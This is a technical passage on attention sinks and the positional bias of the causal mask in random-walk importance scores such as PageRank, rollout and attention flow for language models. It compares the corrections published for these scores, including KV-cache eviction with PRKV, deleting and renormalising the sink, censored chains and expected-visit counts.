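Multiplying by the length of a token's value vector is meant to reflect how much the token adds to the residual stream when another token attends to it. The rule for the first four tokens keeps them in the cache even if their value vectors are short.

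#### The absorbing landmark

PRKV excludes the four sink tokens when it chooses landmarks, so on a long text the BOS token isn't part of the walk. But the causal mask still lets the first landmark attend only to itself, so that landmark becomes the absorbing state. When PRKV evicts tokens during generation, it runs the walk only on the recent window, and the oldest token in the window is absorbing.

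Stopping after three steps limits the first token's score more than the restarts do. With 128 tokens, attention spread evenly, and PRKV's restart distribution, that score would converge to 44% of the total. After three steps it is 15%, which is still about 20 times an equal share.

An inflated score on one token also does little harm in this application, because eviction uses only the ranking. The absorbing token takes up one place in the cache whether its score is 15% or 44%. This may be one reason why α made so little difference when Kim and Park varied it. With the Qwen3-8B model and half the cache deleted, the average score on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, was 48.96 for α = .75, 48.92 for .85 and 49.23 for .95. Running ten steps instead of three changed the average from 48.92 to 48.76. These choices would matter far more for an importance score meant to be read as a proportion.

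Another reason is that most tokens never enter the walk. A text of 10,100 tokens, about the average length in Kim and Park's timing tests on LongBench, has roughly 220 selected tokens with a 64-token window. The rest have a PageRank score of zero, so their order depends only on their value lengths and the small constant. If PRKV keeps half the cache, it chooses more than nine in ten of the kept tokens by value length alone.

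#### Does the walk predict later attention?

Kim and Park tested whether PageRank scores predict which tokens Llama-3.1-8B will attend to later. At sampled points in essays, they scored the recent tokens using one layer of the model and compared the ranking with the attention those tokens later received. PageRank predicted this attention better than recency, token frequency or direct attention from the current token. Deleting tokens by PageRank score also changed the model's predictions least.

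In this test, restarts followed the current token's attention, so PageRank and the direct-attention baseline began with the same information. PageRank then used the attention rows of all recent tokens, while the baseline used only the current token's row. The improvement could therefore come from combining many queries rather than from following indirect paths. A column sum also combines many queries, but the test didn't include one as a baseline.

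### A symmetric chain without an absorbing state

Kim and Park's second version, PRKV-GLB, removes the absorbing state by changing the matrix. The matrix A holds the attention weights that the most recent queries give to all cached tokens. The product S = AᵀA measures how strongly each pair of tokens receives attention from the same queries. Its entry S_ij is the sum over queries q of A_qi A_qj, which stays the same when i and j are swapped, so S is symmetric. Dividing each row of S by its sum gives a transition matrix Q.

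One step of Q has two moves. The walk goes from a token to one of the queries that attended to it, then from that query to one of the tokens it attended to. This lets the walk go from an early token to a later one, which a causal attention matrix doesn't allow. For the four-token example, using all four queries, Q is as follows.

| From | To 1 (BOS) | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BOS) | .80 | .12 | .06 | .02 |
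| 2 | .72 | .18 | .08 | .02 |
| 3 | .63 | .13 | .17 | .07 |
| 4 | .60 | .10 | .20 | .10 |

Position 1 is no longer absorbing, since the walk leaves it with probability of about 0.20. All entries are positive, so the chain has a unique stationary distribution even without restarts.

Dividing the column sums of A by their total gives that distribution without running the walk. Each row of A sums to one, so row i of S sums to d_i, the sum of column i of A, and Q_ij = S_ij/d_i. If the walk is at each token i with probability proportional to d_i, the probability of moving from i to j in the next step is proportional to d_i × S_ij/d_i = S_ij. Summing S_ij over all i gives d_j again, so the distribution is stationary. In the example, it is (3.1, .5, .3, .1)/4 = (.775, .125, .075, .025), the same as the result of one attention step from a uniform start.

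Without restarts, a long walk on the symmetric chain therefore adds no information beyond the column sums, the simplest measure of received attention. With restarts, the scores are a compromise between the restart distribution and the column sums. For the example with α = .85 and a uniform restart, they are (.68, .14, .11, .06), in the same order as the column sums. On larger matrices, restarts or taking only a few steps can change the order, so indirect attention can have some effect.

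PRKV-GLB also avoids most of the mask's bias because it uses only recent queries. All of them can attend to every token before the window, so uniform attention would give those tokens equal column sums. A real sink would still have a large column sum, and the walk would visit it often, but the method keeps the first four tokens regardless of their scores.

### How well PRKV works

The table gives average LongBench scores for Qwen3-8B when each method deletes a given share of the cache. With the full cache, the model scores 47.27. Expected Attention estimates the attention each token will get from future queries, and SnapKV uses the attention each token got from recent queries.

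| Method | 10% deleted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Attention | 48.08 | 48.87 | 48.46 | 45.42 | 37.19 |
| SnapKV | 47.07 | 46.65 | 45.12 | 41.90 | 35.09 |
| PRKV | 47.74 | 48.56 | 48.92 | 46.26 | 37.59 |
| PRKV-GLB | 47.52 | 47.86 | 48.81 | 45.84 | 39.09 |
| Value length only | 48.68 | 48.76 | 48.53 | 44.66 | 35.17 |
| PRKV without value length | 46.05 | 44.30 | 41.24 | 37.42 | 32.86 |
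| PRKV-GLB without value length | 47.10 | 46.70 | 45.02 | 41.86 | 35.93 |

Value length alone scores higher than both versions of PRKV when the method deletes at most a quarter of the cache. The walk helps when little of the cache is kept. With 90% deleted, adding the walk to value length raises the score by 2.4 points in the main version and 3.9 in the symmetric one.

The last row fits the calculation for the symmetric chain. Without value length, PRKV-GLB stays within .1 points of SnapKV until three quarters of the cache is removed, and it leads by .8 when 90% is removed. A PageRank score on this chain therefore performs much like a direct measure of recent attention. Kim and Park's ablations use two, three or ten steps, not one, so they don't show whether PRKV would do worse if it multiplied value length by direct attention instead of the PageRank score.

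Other methods score higher in several settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, Expected Attention beats PRKV by less than 0.2 points when 10% or 25% of the cache is deleted. On Gemma-3-12B, SnapKV leads at 75% deletion, and TOVA, which removes tokens with low attention, leads at 90%. TOVA scores 38.39 there, compared with 37.55 for PRKV-GLB and 35.82 for PRKV. On RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-text tasks, the PRKV versions and Expected Attention are often within half a point of each other.

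The two versions also differ in tests that hide a single fact in a long text. With half the cache deleted, the main version does poorly when the fact lies in the first tenth of the text, while the symmetric version is more stable. Kim and Park suggest that the landmarks may represent such a fact poorly or connect it only weakly to recent tokens. A bias toward early positions doesn't help here, because a token outside the selected set gets no score from the walk.

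They tested eviction during generation with a reasoning model on mathematics problems. With an eightfold smaller cache on MATH-500, PRKV-GLB solved 52.4% of the problems, the same as with the largest cache, while PRKV solved 47.4% and Expected Attention 46.0%. On the 30 problems of AIME25, TOVA solved eleven with an eightfold smaller cache, compared with seven for PRKV-GLB and six for PRKV. TOVA solved only nine with the largest cache, so some of this difference is probably chance.

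### PageRank as a guide for fine-tuning

Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, use PageRank to decide which words to emphasize when training a language model. They train Llama-2-7B to recall a relevant fact before answering a question. They build a graph from the model's max-pooled attention weights on the question and the fact, then rank its tokens by PageRank. The top 30 tokens get a weight of 1.1 in the training loss instead of 1, as do names and other entities in the fact.

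If the graph keeps the direction of attention, this ranking has the same bias towards early positions as the even head. Position 1 attends only to itself in every head, so taking the maximum over heads leaves it with no link to any other token. The fact comes after the question in the input, so the ranking would mostly choose tokens from the question. Hu and colleagues don't compare the PageRank tokens with tokens chosen by position alone.

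The measured benefit of the PageRank tokens is small. A test on 300 questions measured how well the model's uncertainty about the words of the fact predicted that it would prefer a false answer. The rank correlation was .2088 when all words counted equally, .2109 with extra weight on entities, and .2129 with extra weight on both entities and PageRank tokens. With 300 cases, the .002 gain from adding PageRank tokens is too small to show that the ranking found anything useful.

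*GraphGhost* (2025) also lists the tokens with the highest PageRank in several language models, but it computes PageRank on a graph traced from the models' behaviour, not on a raw attention matrix. Its scores therefore need a different baseline, because the one calculated for uniform causal attention applies only to walks on attention weights.

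## Removing the sink column and renormalising

Another way to deal with a dominant BOS token is to remove its column from the matrix. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how vision-language models name objects in unexpected scenes, does this before measuring attention to an image, and calls zeroing BOS attention a common practice. It averages the heads in each layer, sets the BOS column to zero, divides each row by its new sum and then averages the layers. The correction works reasonably well for scores like this one, which use only one step of the chain. It fails for stationary scores because the token after BOS becomes absorbing.

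### What the correction computes

Suppose the sink is at position 1. For the remaining positions, the corrected weight is

B_ij = A_ij / (1 − A_i1)

Removing the sink's column requires removing its row too. Under a causal mask, the BOS token attends only to itself, so zeroing its column leaves its row with a sum of zero, and the row can't be renormalised.

The four-token example becomes a matrix of three rows:

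| Query position | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | .67 | .33 | 0 |
| 4 | .25 | .5 | .25 |

Position 4 gave the BOS token .6, so its other weights of .1, .2 and .1 are each divided by .4.

B_ij is the probability that the random walk steps from i to j, given that it does not step to the sink. It is also the weight the softmax would assign from the same scores if the mask hid the BOS token, because removing one term from the softmax's denominator rescales the other weights by the same factor.

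This equivalence holds for one head with its scores fixed. Removing the token from the input would change the vectors in every later layer, and therefore the scores. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that when a model has always had a BOS token in training, removing it makes the sink disappear and greatly reduces performance. Deleting a column from a saved attention matrix has no effect on the model, so it can't show what the model would do without the sink.

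Conditioning each step on avoiding the BOS token is also different from conditioning the whole walk on avoiding it. After two steps from position 4, the corrected chain is at positions 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of .65, .29 and .06. Among two-step walks on the original matrix that never enter the BOS token, the probabilities are .58, .33 and .08. The corrected chain gives position 2 too much weight because a walk there has only a .2 chance of avoiding the BOS token at the next step, and renormalising raises that chance to 1.

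### The next token becomes absorbing

Position 2 could attend to the BOS token and itself. With the BOS token gone, it can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0) whatever the head has learned. The proof of absorption then applies to position 2, and TokenRank on the corrected matrix is 1 for position 2 and 0 for positions 3 and 4.

Restarts don't solve this. With α = .85 and a uniform restart, position 2 has 83% of the total PageRank score on the renormalised matrix. On the original matrix, it had 40% of the score that did not go to the BOS token. If a head attended equally to every visible token in a three-token sequence, the first token would get 81%, so nearly all of the 83% comes from position.

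Deleting position 2 as well moves the problem to position 3:

| Deleted positions | Absorbing position | PageRank of the remaining positions, in order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | .85, .06, .05, .04 |
| 1 | 2 | .83, .11, .06 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | .90, .10 |

Each deletion leaves a lower-triangular matrix whose rows sum to one, so the only nonzero entry in its first row is a 1. Repeating the deletion until only the last token is left never produces a stationary distribution that compares the tokens.

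New sinks can also appear after removing sink tokens from the model's input. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) studies language models that read a graph as a series of tokens. After researchers pruned the sink tokens, LLaGA formed new sinks across many other positions, while TEA-GLM largely lost its sinks. Whether sinks return depends on the model, because it computes its attention again on the pruned input, whereas the absorbing position always returns because it depends only on the mask.

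### Scores of one or a few steps

In a single step, the walk doesn't have time to collect at the new absorbing position. Row 4 of the corrected matrix is (.25, .5, .25), which keeps the original ratio of 1:2:1 between the three tokens. The correction therefore doesn't change the ranking for a single query and only makes the differences easier to see. It can change the ranking for a sum over several queries, because each row is divided by a different number.

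Deleting the sink column also lets the walk take more steps before it is absorbed. Suppose every later token gives the BOS token .6 of its attention and spreads the rest evenly. The walk then reaches the BOS token after about 1.7 steps on average. After deletion and renormalising, attention is even, and a walk from the last of the 1,024 remaining tokens takes about 8.5 steps on average to reach the first. Two or three steps can therefore give some information about indirect attention, although they already favour early tokens.

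Kim and Park used a broader version of this correction when they tested whether PageRank predicts later attention. They averaged the heads, kept only the weights among tokens in a recent window and rescaled each row to sum to one. This removes the BOS token along with everything else before the window. The oldest token in the window becomes absorbing, but they did not need a long walk because the agreement between the scores and later attention settled after a few steps. They also measured later attention only within the window, so the test shows that the scores can rank recent tokens but does not show how to treat the sink.

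#### Before or after rollout

With several layers, the result depends on whether one deletes the sink from each layer's matrix before rollout or from the matrix product afterwards. The table shows both results for two layers with the same four-token matrix, λ = ½ and the walk starting at position 4.

| When the BOS token is deleted | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From each attention matrix, before mixing with the identity | .29 | .32 | .39 |
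| From the finished rollout | .14 | .23 | .63 |

Deleting the sink column before mixing in the residual path overstates attention to the other tokens. In the original layer, position 4 gives .4 of its attention to tokens other than BOS, so those weights add up to .2 after mixing. Renormalising before mixing raises their sum to .5, the same as the weight on the residual path. An analyst who deletes the sink first should therefore reduce λ for rows with a large sink weight.

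Deleting the sink column after computing the rollout avoids this inflation, but the rollout may already have collapsed onto the BOS token. In the earlier example with 24 such layers and λ = ½, only about 0.00002 of the weight is outside the BOS token. After rescaling, position 2 has more than four fifths of that remaining weight.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) removes sinks after rollout. In six models, three of them causal, rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences. The paper sets to zero any value more than three standard deviations above its row's mean. This rule can remove sinks away from the first position, but it can't work on very short texts. A row needs at least 11 entries for any value to pass the threshold, because even a token that holds all the weight in a row of n entries is only √(n −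 1) standard deviations above the mean.

### What renormalising hides

A head that gives the BOS token .98 of its attention has .02 left for all other tokens. If one of them receives .01, removing the BOS column and renormalising multiplies that weight by 50, to .5. A head that gave the BOS token nothing and the other token half its attention would also score .5, although it would move 50 times as much of that token's value vector.

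This matters most when averaging heads. Suppose that for one query, an idle head and an active head have the following weights:

| | BOS | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle head | .98 | .01 | .005 | .005 |
| Active head | .2 | .24 | .32 | .24 |
| Renormalise each head, then average | – | .40 | .33 | .28 |
| Average the heads, then renormalise | – | .30 | .40 | .30 |

Token A ranks highest if we renormalise each head before averaging, but token B ranks highest if we average the heads before renormalising. The second method gives a weighted average of the renormalised heads, weighting each head by its attention to tokens other than BOS. Here the idle head's weight is .02 and the other head's is .8, so the idle head has almost no influence.

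*COOCo* averages the heads of a layer before renormalising, so heads that mostly attend to the BOS token have little effect within that layer. But it renormalises each layer before averaging the layers, so a layer whose heads mostly attend to BOS counts as much as any other.

Evidence from pruning suggests that the sink weight is worth keeping. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored heads by their average attention to the BOS token and then removed one head at a time. In three models, removing a high-scoring head barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and in some cases lowered accuracy.

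They also removed many high-scoring heads at once. With a pruning ratio of 12.5%, the average accuracy of Gemma-3-4B on eight tasks fell only from .648 to .641. At a ratio of 25%, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell further, from .673 to .631, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6, so some of the removed heads were useful.

The BOS score was a more reliable sign of redundancy in deep layers than in early ones. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, removing many of the early heads made little difference even though their scores were low. The score is also an average over queries, so a head that is idle for most queries may still be active for a few. Weighting each query by 1 − A_i1, instead of using a single weight per head, would account for this.

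*Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) locates objects in videos by applying rollout to language models that also process images. Before combining the heads of a layer, it weights each head by how much attention that head gives to visual tokens, with the largest weight set to 1. A head that attends mainly to the BOS token therefore gets a small weight, and the method doesn't need to identify the sink.

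### Resetting the sink to the average

One can give the sink an ordinary weight instead of deleting it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, where they train language models on pairs of better and worse responses. The standard method weights every token of a response equally. They instead ask the model which response is better and weight each response's tokens by the attention they get from the model's one-token verdict.

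The first token of each response drew a large share of this attention, 12.55% in one Llama-3-8B model and 8.25% in another, although it was usually only the start of a stock opening phrase. For a response of n tokens, the correction resets this token's weight to 1/n and rescales the others so that the weights still sum to one. The better responses for the first model average about 269 tokens. At that length, the first token's weight drops from 12.55% to 0.37%, and the other weights rise by about 14%.

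The reset deals only with a sink whose position is known in advance. For the first model, the heaviest token in a better response still held 12.4% of the weight on average after the reset. Many of the most heavily weighted tokens were words such as "Yes", "No" and "True". These may be informative about a response's quality, or they may attract attention for other reasons, and the weights alone don't show which.

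Resetting row 4 of the four-token example gives (.25, .19, .38, .19). The BOS token stays in the matrix with the weight an even head would give it. Applying the same rule to rows 2 and 3 removes the sink from the whole matrix, but position 1 is still absorbing. With α = .85, the PageRank score of position 1 falls from 85% to 77%, the same as under the even head. The reset therefore helps tell the sink and the mask apart, because it removes the effect of the sink and leaves that of the mask.

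### Correcting column sums for position

The simplest way to correct a token's column sum for the causal mask is to divide it by the number of queries that can attend to it, as Gu and colleagues do in their sink metric. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* divides instead by the number of queries whose weight on the token is not zero. The two averages are equal in exact arithmetic. But if small weights round to zero, a token that gets 0.5 from one query and zero from 99 others has an average of 0.5 by the second method, instead of 0.005.

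As the even head showed, this average still favours early tokens. A more complete correction divides each column sum by the column sum that the even head would give. For position j of n, this baseline is

1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

because each query i that can see the token gives it 1/i. A score above 1 means that the token received more attention than its position alone would bring.

| Score | Four-token example | Even head |
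|---|---|---|
| Column sum divided by the number of queries | .78, .17, .15, .10 | .52, .36, .29, .25 |
| Column sum divided by the even baseline | 1.49, .46, .51, .40 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| BOS deleted, then divided by the baseline for three tokens | –, 1.05, 1.00, .75 | –, 1, 1, 1 |

The differences between positions 2 and 3 are small enough that their ranking depends on the correction. The second correction puts position 3 slightly ahead, while the other two put position 2 ahead. Position 2 scores lower in the second row because the BOS token receives .8 of position 2's attention, where an even head would give it .5. Deleting the BOS token first removes this effect, but it leaves position 2 with only itself to attend to, so position 2 always receives a full unit of attention from itself.

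The even baseline also makes scores at the end of a text unreliable. The last of 1,000 tokens has a baseline of .001, so if it attends to itself with a weight of .05, it scores 50 based on a single query. Leaving out the last few tokens, or requiring a minimum number of queries, would avoid the problem.

Abnar and Zuidema advise normalising for the number of visible positions. With a transition matrix, this correction can only work on the final scores, by comparing them with the same calculation for an even head. Multiplying row i by i would make every weight in an even head 1, but the rows of a transition matrix have to sum to one, and dividing each row by its new sum cancels the multiplication.

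*LLM as Effective Streaming Processor* (2025) shows attention maps with and without the sink. It also rescales each column, rather than each row, so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This makes it easier to see which queries attend most to a given token, but the rescaled values can't be used to rank the tokens, because every column has the same maximum.

No published study appears to have compared these corrections on the same model. In the nearest test, Kim and Park compared PageRank scores from a recent window with scores from the full attention matrix, on five samples in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The rankings generally agreed better as the window grew. But the full matrix has its own absorbing first token, so agreement with it doesn't show that a score is right. A better test would compare each corrected score with the effect of removing tokens from the input.

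### Attention flow in decoders

Alongside rollout, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow, which needs its own correction for position. It treats each attention weight as a capacity and calculates the maximum flow between an output position and an input token. The smallest weight on a path limits how much that path can carry, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" compared the token scores from attention flow and attention rollout with the effect of blanking out each input token, using a six-layer model without a causal mask. For scores traced from the third layer, the rank correlation with that effect was .70 for flow and .51 for rollout. From the sixth layer, it was .70 for flow, .71 for rollout and .29 for raw attention.

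Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) extended attention flow to decoder (causal) transformers in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. They kept the start token in the flow network. In GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, the first token contributed most to the flow whatever the input. They suggested that this may be useful for DialoGPT, since many Reddit comments are very short.

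The mask offers a simpler explanation. Take two layers without a residual path, and calculate the flow from position 4 to each input token:

| Attention in both layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-token example | 1 | .4 | .2 | .1 |
| Even head | 1 | .75 | .5 | .25 |

The first token gets the largest possible flow in both cases. Every position can attend to it, so flow can reach it through all four positions in the middle. Flow to token 4 can go only through position 4. The first-token bias in GPT-2 and DialoGPT therefore need not come from the training data, and the bias alone doesn't show that the models have a sink.

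Metzger and colleagues recognised that position affects the flow. They require every input token to get the same score if every pipe has the same capacity. With two or more layers, the flow from input token m to the prediction of token n is then n − m times the capacity of one pipe, because it can pass through that many positions. Dividing by n − m would meet the requirement. The divisor printed in the paper is 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens. This simplifies to 1 + O − n, which does not depend on m, so it divides the scores of all input tokens by the same number and can't reduce the first token's advantage. The accompanying code may use a different formula.

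For the even head above, dividing each score by the number of available positions (4, 3, 2 and 1) makes all the scores equal at .25. For the four-token example, the same division gives .25, .13, .10 and .10. The first token still leads because of its large attention weights, but by much less than before.

Researchers also disagree about whether these flows are Shapley values, which would make them a fair division of a joint result. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) argues that they are, on the grounds that tokens in the same layer don't depend on one another. Metzger and colleagues object that flows from such tokens may have to share the limited capacity of the same pipe further on. In the four-token example, the separate flows add up to 1.7, although position 4 can take in only 1.

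They solve this by defining the joint result as the sum of the separate flows, which makes each flow a Shapley value by definition. They acknowledge that this is trivial. It also holds for any set of flows, including those with a strong first-token bias, so it doesn't correct for position.

### A sink that the walk can leave

Deleting the sink treats it as if it led to no other token. That is reasonable for the BOS token, but a sink in the middle of a text attends to earlier tokens, and in a bidirectional model it attends to later ones too. One can remove such a sink and still keep the paths through it by recording the walk only when it is at other tokens. The result is called the censored chain, and its transition matrix is the stochastic complement.

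Let s be the sink. A walk at position i can go straight to j, or it can enter the sink, stay there for any number of steps and then leave for j. When the walk leaves the sink, it goes to j with probability A_sj / (1 − A_ss). The censored chain therefore moves from i to j with probability

A_ij + A_is × A_sj / (1 − A_ss)

Suppose position 3 of a causal text is a comma with the row (.1, .4, .5, 0), and position 4 has the row (.1, .1, .7, .1). The table shows the two ways of removing the comma from row 4.

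| Method | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and renormalise | .33 | .33 | .33 |
| Censored chain | .24 | .66 | .10 |

Deletion redistributes position 4's weight of .7 on the comma among the other positions it attends to, in proportion to their existing weights. The censored chain sends that weight where the comma attends, which is mostly position 2. If the comma passes on information from position 2, the censored chain represents indirect attention better than deletion does. But if the comma's value vector is close to zero, almost nothing passes through it, and the censored chain overstates how much information position 4 receives from position 2.

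The two methods can differ even more in the long run. In the earlier bidirectional version of the four-token example, the stationary distribution was (.55, .25, .14, .06). The censored chain for positions 2 to 4 has (.56, .31, .14), which is the original with the first entry removed and the rest rescaled. Deletion gives (1, 0, 0) because the walk in this example can get from an earlier token to a later one only through the BOS token, so deleting that token makes position 2 absorbing.

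The censored chain can't replace deletion when the sink is a BOS token under a causal mask. In that case A_ss is 1, so the walk never leaves the sink and the formula divides by zero. If the sink is a comma instead, removing it from the causal matrix leaves position 1 absorbing, so TokenRank still gives position 1 the entire score.

The method doesn't carry over directly to rollout either. Each step of a rollout belongs to one layer, but the censored chain counts a visit to the sink and the step out of it as a single step. Two walks with the same number of recorded steps could then be in different layers. Because each layer has its own attention matrix, one would have to trace the routes through the sink layer by layer, which ordinary rollout already does if the sink stays in the matrix.

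## Treating the sink as an exit and counting visits before it

Renormalising after removing the BOS token rescales each row so that the remaining weights sum to one. If one deletes the BOS token's row and column without renormalising, each row sums to less than one, and the missing part is the probability that the walk steps to the BOS token. The BOS token then acts as an exit, where the walk still always ends, but the tokens it visits on the way depend on the head's weights.

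### Expected visits

For the four-token example, the remaining weights form a matrix Q, shown here with the exit probabilities beside it:

| From | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Exit to BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .2 | 0 | 0 | .8 |
| 3 | .2 | .1 | 0 | .7 |
| 4 | .1 | .2 | .1 | .6 |

The entry of Q^k for positions i and j is the probability that a walk from i is at j after k steps and has not yet reached the BOS token. Adding these probabilities over every k gives the expected number of visits to j:

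N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^(−1)

*A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* (2022) calls N the fundamental matrix of the chain. The identity matrix at the front counts the start as a first visit.

Since Q is triangular, one can find the visits without inverting anything. Let n_j be the expected visits to position j for a walk that starts at position 4:

- n_4 = 1 + .1n_4, so n_4 = 1/.9 = 1.11
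- n_3 = .2n_4 + .1n_3, so n_3 = .222/.9 = .25
- n_2 = .1n_4 + .2n_3 + .2n_2, so n_2 = .160/.8 = .20

The three numbers add up to 1.56, which is the average number of steps from position 4 to the BOS token. *Avoidance Markov Metrics and Node Pivotality Ranking* (2018) gives the general rule that the expected time to reach the exit is the row sum of the fundamental matrix. Multiplying each position's visits by its exit probability gives .16, .17 and .67, the chances that the walk leaves from positions 2, 3 and 4. These sum to one, so the walk is certain to exit.

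Visit counts preserve the information about the sink's strength that renormalising discards. A head that puts 98% of its attention on the BOS token produces hardly any visits after the starting one, so it has little influence on an average over heads.

Self-attention inflates the count. A token that gives itself a weight of .9 gets ten visits on average each time the walk arrives, although the model applies the matrix only once. The probability that the walk ever visits a token avoids this problem. It equals n_j divided by the expected number of visits to j for a walk that starts at j. From position 4, the probability is .20/1.25 = .16 for position 2 and .25/1.11 = .22 for position 3.

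### Correcting visits for position

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly and the walk starts somewhere after position j. Sooner or later it lands among the first j positions, and it is equally likely to land on any of them, so it visits position j with probability 1/j. Once there, it stays with probability 1/j at each step, which makes j/(j − 1) visits per arrival. The expected number of visits is therefore

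1/j × j/(j − 1) = 1/(j − 1)

This doesn't depend on where the walk starts, as long as it starts later than j. A walk from position 1,000 makes an average of one visit to position 2, 0.11 visits to position 10 and 0.01 to position 100. Visit counts are therefore also biased toward early tokens and need a baseline. If the walk is equally likely to start at any position in the text, the baseline is exactly 1/(j − 1) for every position after the first, counting the start as a visit.

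| From a uniform start | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, four-token example | .43 | .34 | .28 |
| Visits, even head | 1 | .50 | .33 |
| Visits, even apart from the sink | .42 | .34 | .29 |
| Example divided by even head | .43 | .68 | .83 |
| Example divided by even head with sink | 1.02 | 1.00 | .96 |

Dividing by the even head reverses the order of the tokens, mostly because of the sink. The example's BOS token ends most walks early, so fewer reach position 2 than in an even head. The third row of the table uses a baseline that gives the BOS token the same weight as the example does in each attention row and spreads only the rest evenly. Compared with that baseline, the example has almost no preference among positions 2 to 4. The baseline with the sink is therefore the better one for finding which ordinary tokens a head favours.

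### Sending the walk back to the start

A walk that returns to a chosen start whenever it would step to the BOS token never ends, so it has a useful stationary distribution. Each trip from the start to the exit has the same expected number of visits to each position, so over many trips, the share of time at a position is its expected visits divided by the average trip length. With position 4 as the start, the shares are .20/1.56 = .13, .25/1.56 = .16 and 1.11/1.56 = .71.

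One can check this against the matrix. Adding each row's exit probability to the column for position 4 changes row 4 to (.1, .2, .7), row 3 to (.2, .1, .7) and row 2 to (.2, 0, .8). After one step, the probability at position 2 is .2 × .13 + .2 × .16 + .1 × .71 = .13, the same as before.

PageRank also sends the walk back, but at a fixed rate that the analyst chooses (.15 for α = .85). In the return chain, the head's attention weights set the rate, which is .6 at position 4 and .8 at position 2.

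| Restarts at position 4 | BOS | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from the BOS token | – | .13 | .16 | .71 |
| PageRank, α = .85 | .78 | .02 | .03 | .16 |
| PageRank, BOS score dropped and the rest rescaled | – | .11 | .14 | .75 |

The BOS token has most of the PageRank score because a walk that reaches it has to wait there for the next restart. The other scores are nearly in proportion to the visits. For the positions after the first, the PageRank scores are

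(1 − α)u(I + αQ + α²Q² + …)

where u is now the restart distribution over those positions. This is the same sum as for expected visits, except that it discounts the k-th step by α^k. As α approaches 1, the BOS token's score approaches 1 and the others approach zero, but the ratios between the others approach the ratios of expected visits. TokenRank is the limit itself, in which those ratios have disappeared.

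A simple way to get a usable score from PageRank on a causal matrix is to run it with the sink in place and then ignore the sink's score. Deleting the sink column first and renormalising gives a different result, because position 2 becomes absorbing. The return chain matches PageRank on the renormalised matrix only if every later token gives the BOS token the same weight, which then serves as 1 − α.

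### Keeping only the walks that have not exited

Another possible long-run score is the distribution of the walk's position given that it has not yet reached the BOS token. This approaches the quasi-stationary distribution as the number of steps grows. The table follows a walk that starts at position 4.

| Steps | Chance of not having exited | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
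| 1 | .4 | .25 | .50 | .25 |
| 2 | .12 | .58 | .33 | .08 |
| 3 | .03 | .77 | .20 | .03 |
| 4 | .0068 | .87 | .12 | .01 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Position 2 ends up with all the probability because its self-attention weight, .2, is the largest of the three, so the few walks that last longest are the ones that stay there. The quasi-stationary distribution is the row eigenvector of Q for its largest eigenvalue, which here is Q's largest diagonal entry.

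If the largest entry belongs to a later position k, the distribution covers positions 2 to k, and every token after k gets zero. For example, changing row 3 to (.3, .2, .5, 0) gives .4 to position 2, .6 to position 3 and zero to position 4. In an even head, position 2 has the largest self-attention weight after position 1, so it gets the entire score however long the text is.

On a single causal matrix, the stationary distribution and the probability of eventually reaching the first token are the same for every text, and the quasi-stationary distribution gives zero probability to every token after the one with the largest self-attention weight. Expected visits, visit probabilities, the time to exit and discounted sums such as PageRank depend on the learned weights throughout the matrix, because they measure what happens before the walk ends.

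### Published scores of this kind

Several attribution methods use the same matrix inverse or a closely related matrix, but none of the four below treats the BOS token as the exit.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes the closest method, CAGE, which traces an answer back to the prompt. Each generated token has a row of influence scores over all earlier tokens, with negative scores set to zero and the rest scaled to sum to one. Prompt tokens have rows of zeros, so a walk that starts at the answer goes back through the generated text and stops at the first prompt token it reaches. If A is the matrix of these rows, A(I − A)^(−1) gives the probability of stopping at each prompt token.

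Suppose the first generated token gives weight .7 to prompt token P and .3 to prompt token R. The second gives .1 to P, .3 to R and .6 to the first generated token. If we count only direct influence, R is three times as important as P for the second token. If we also count influence through the first generated token, P gets .1 + .6 × .7 = .52 and R gets .3 + .6 × .3 = .48.

The endpoint of a walk is informative here because the walk can end in many places. Walker and Ewetz tested the method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three datasets that require several steps of retrieval or reasoning, and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over direct attribution. The scores can come from any attribution method, but if they were raw attention weights, the BOS token would be one of the endpoints and could account for most of the total.

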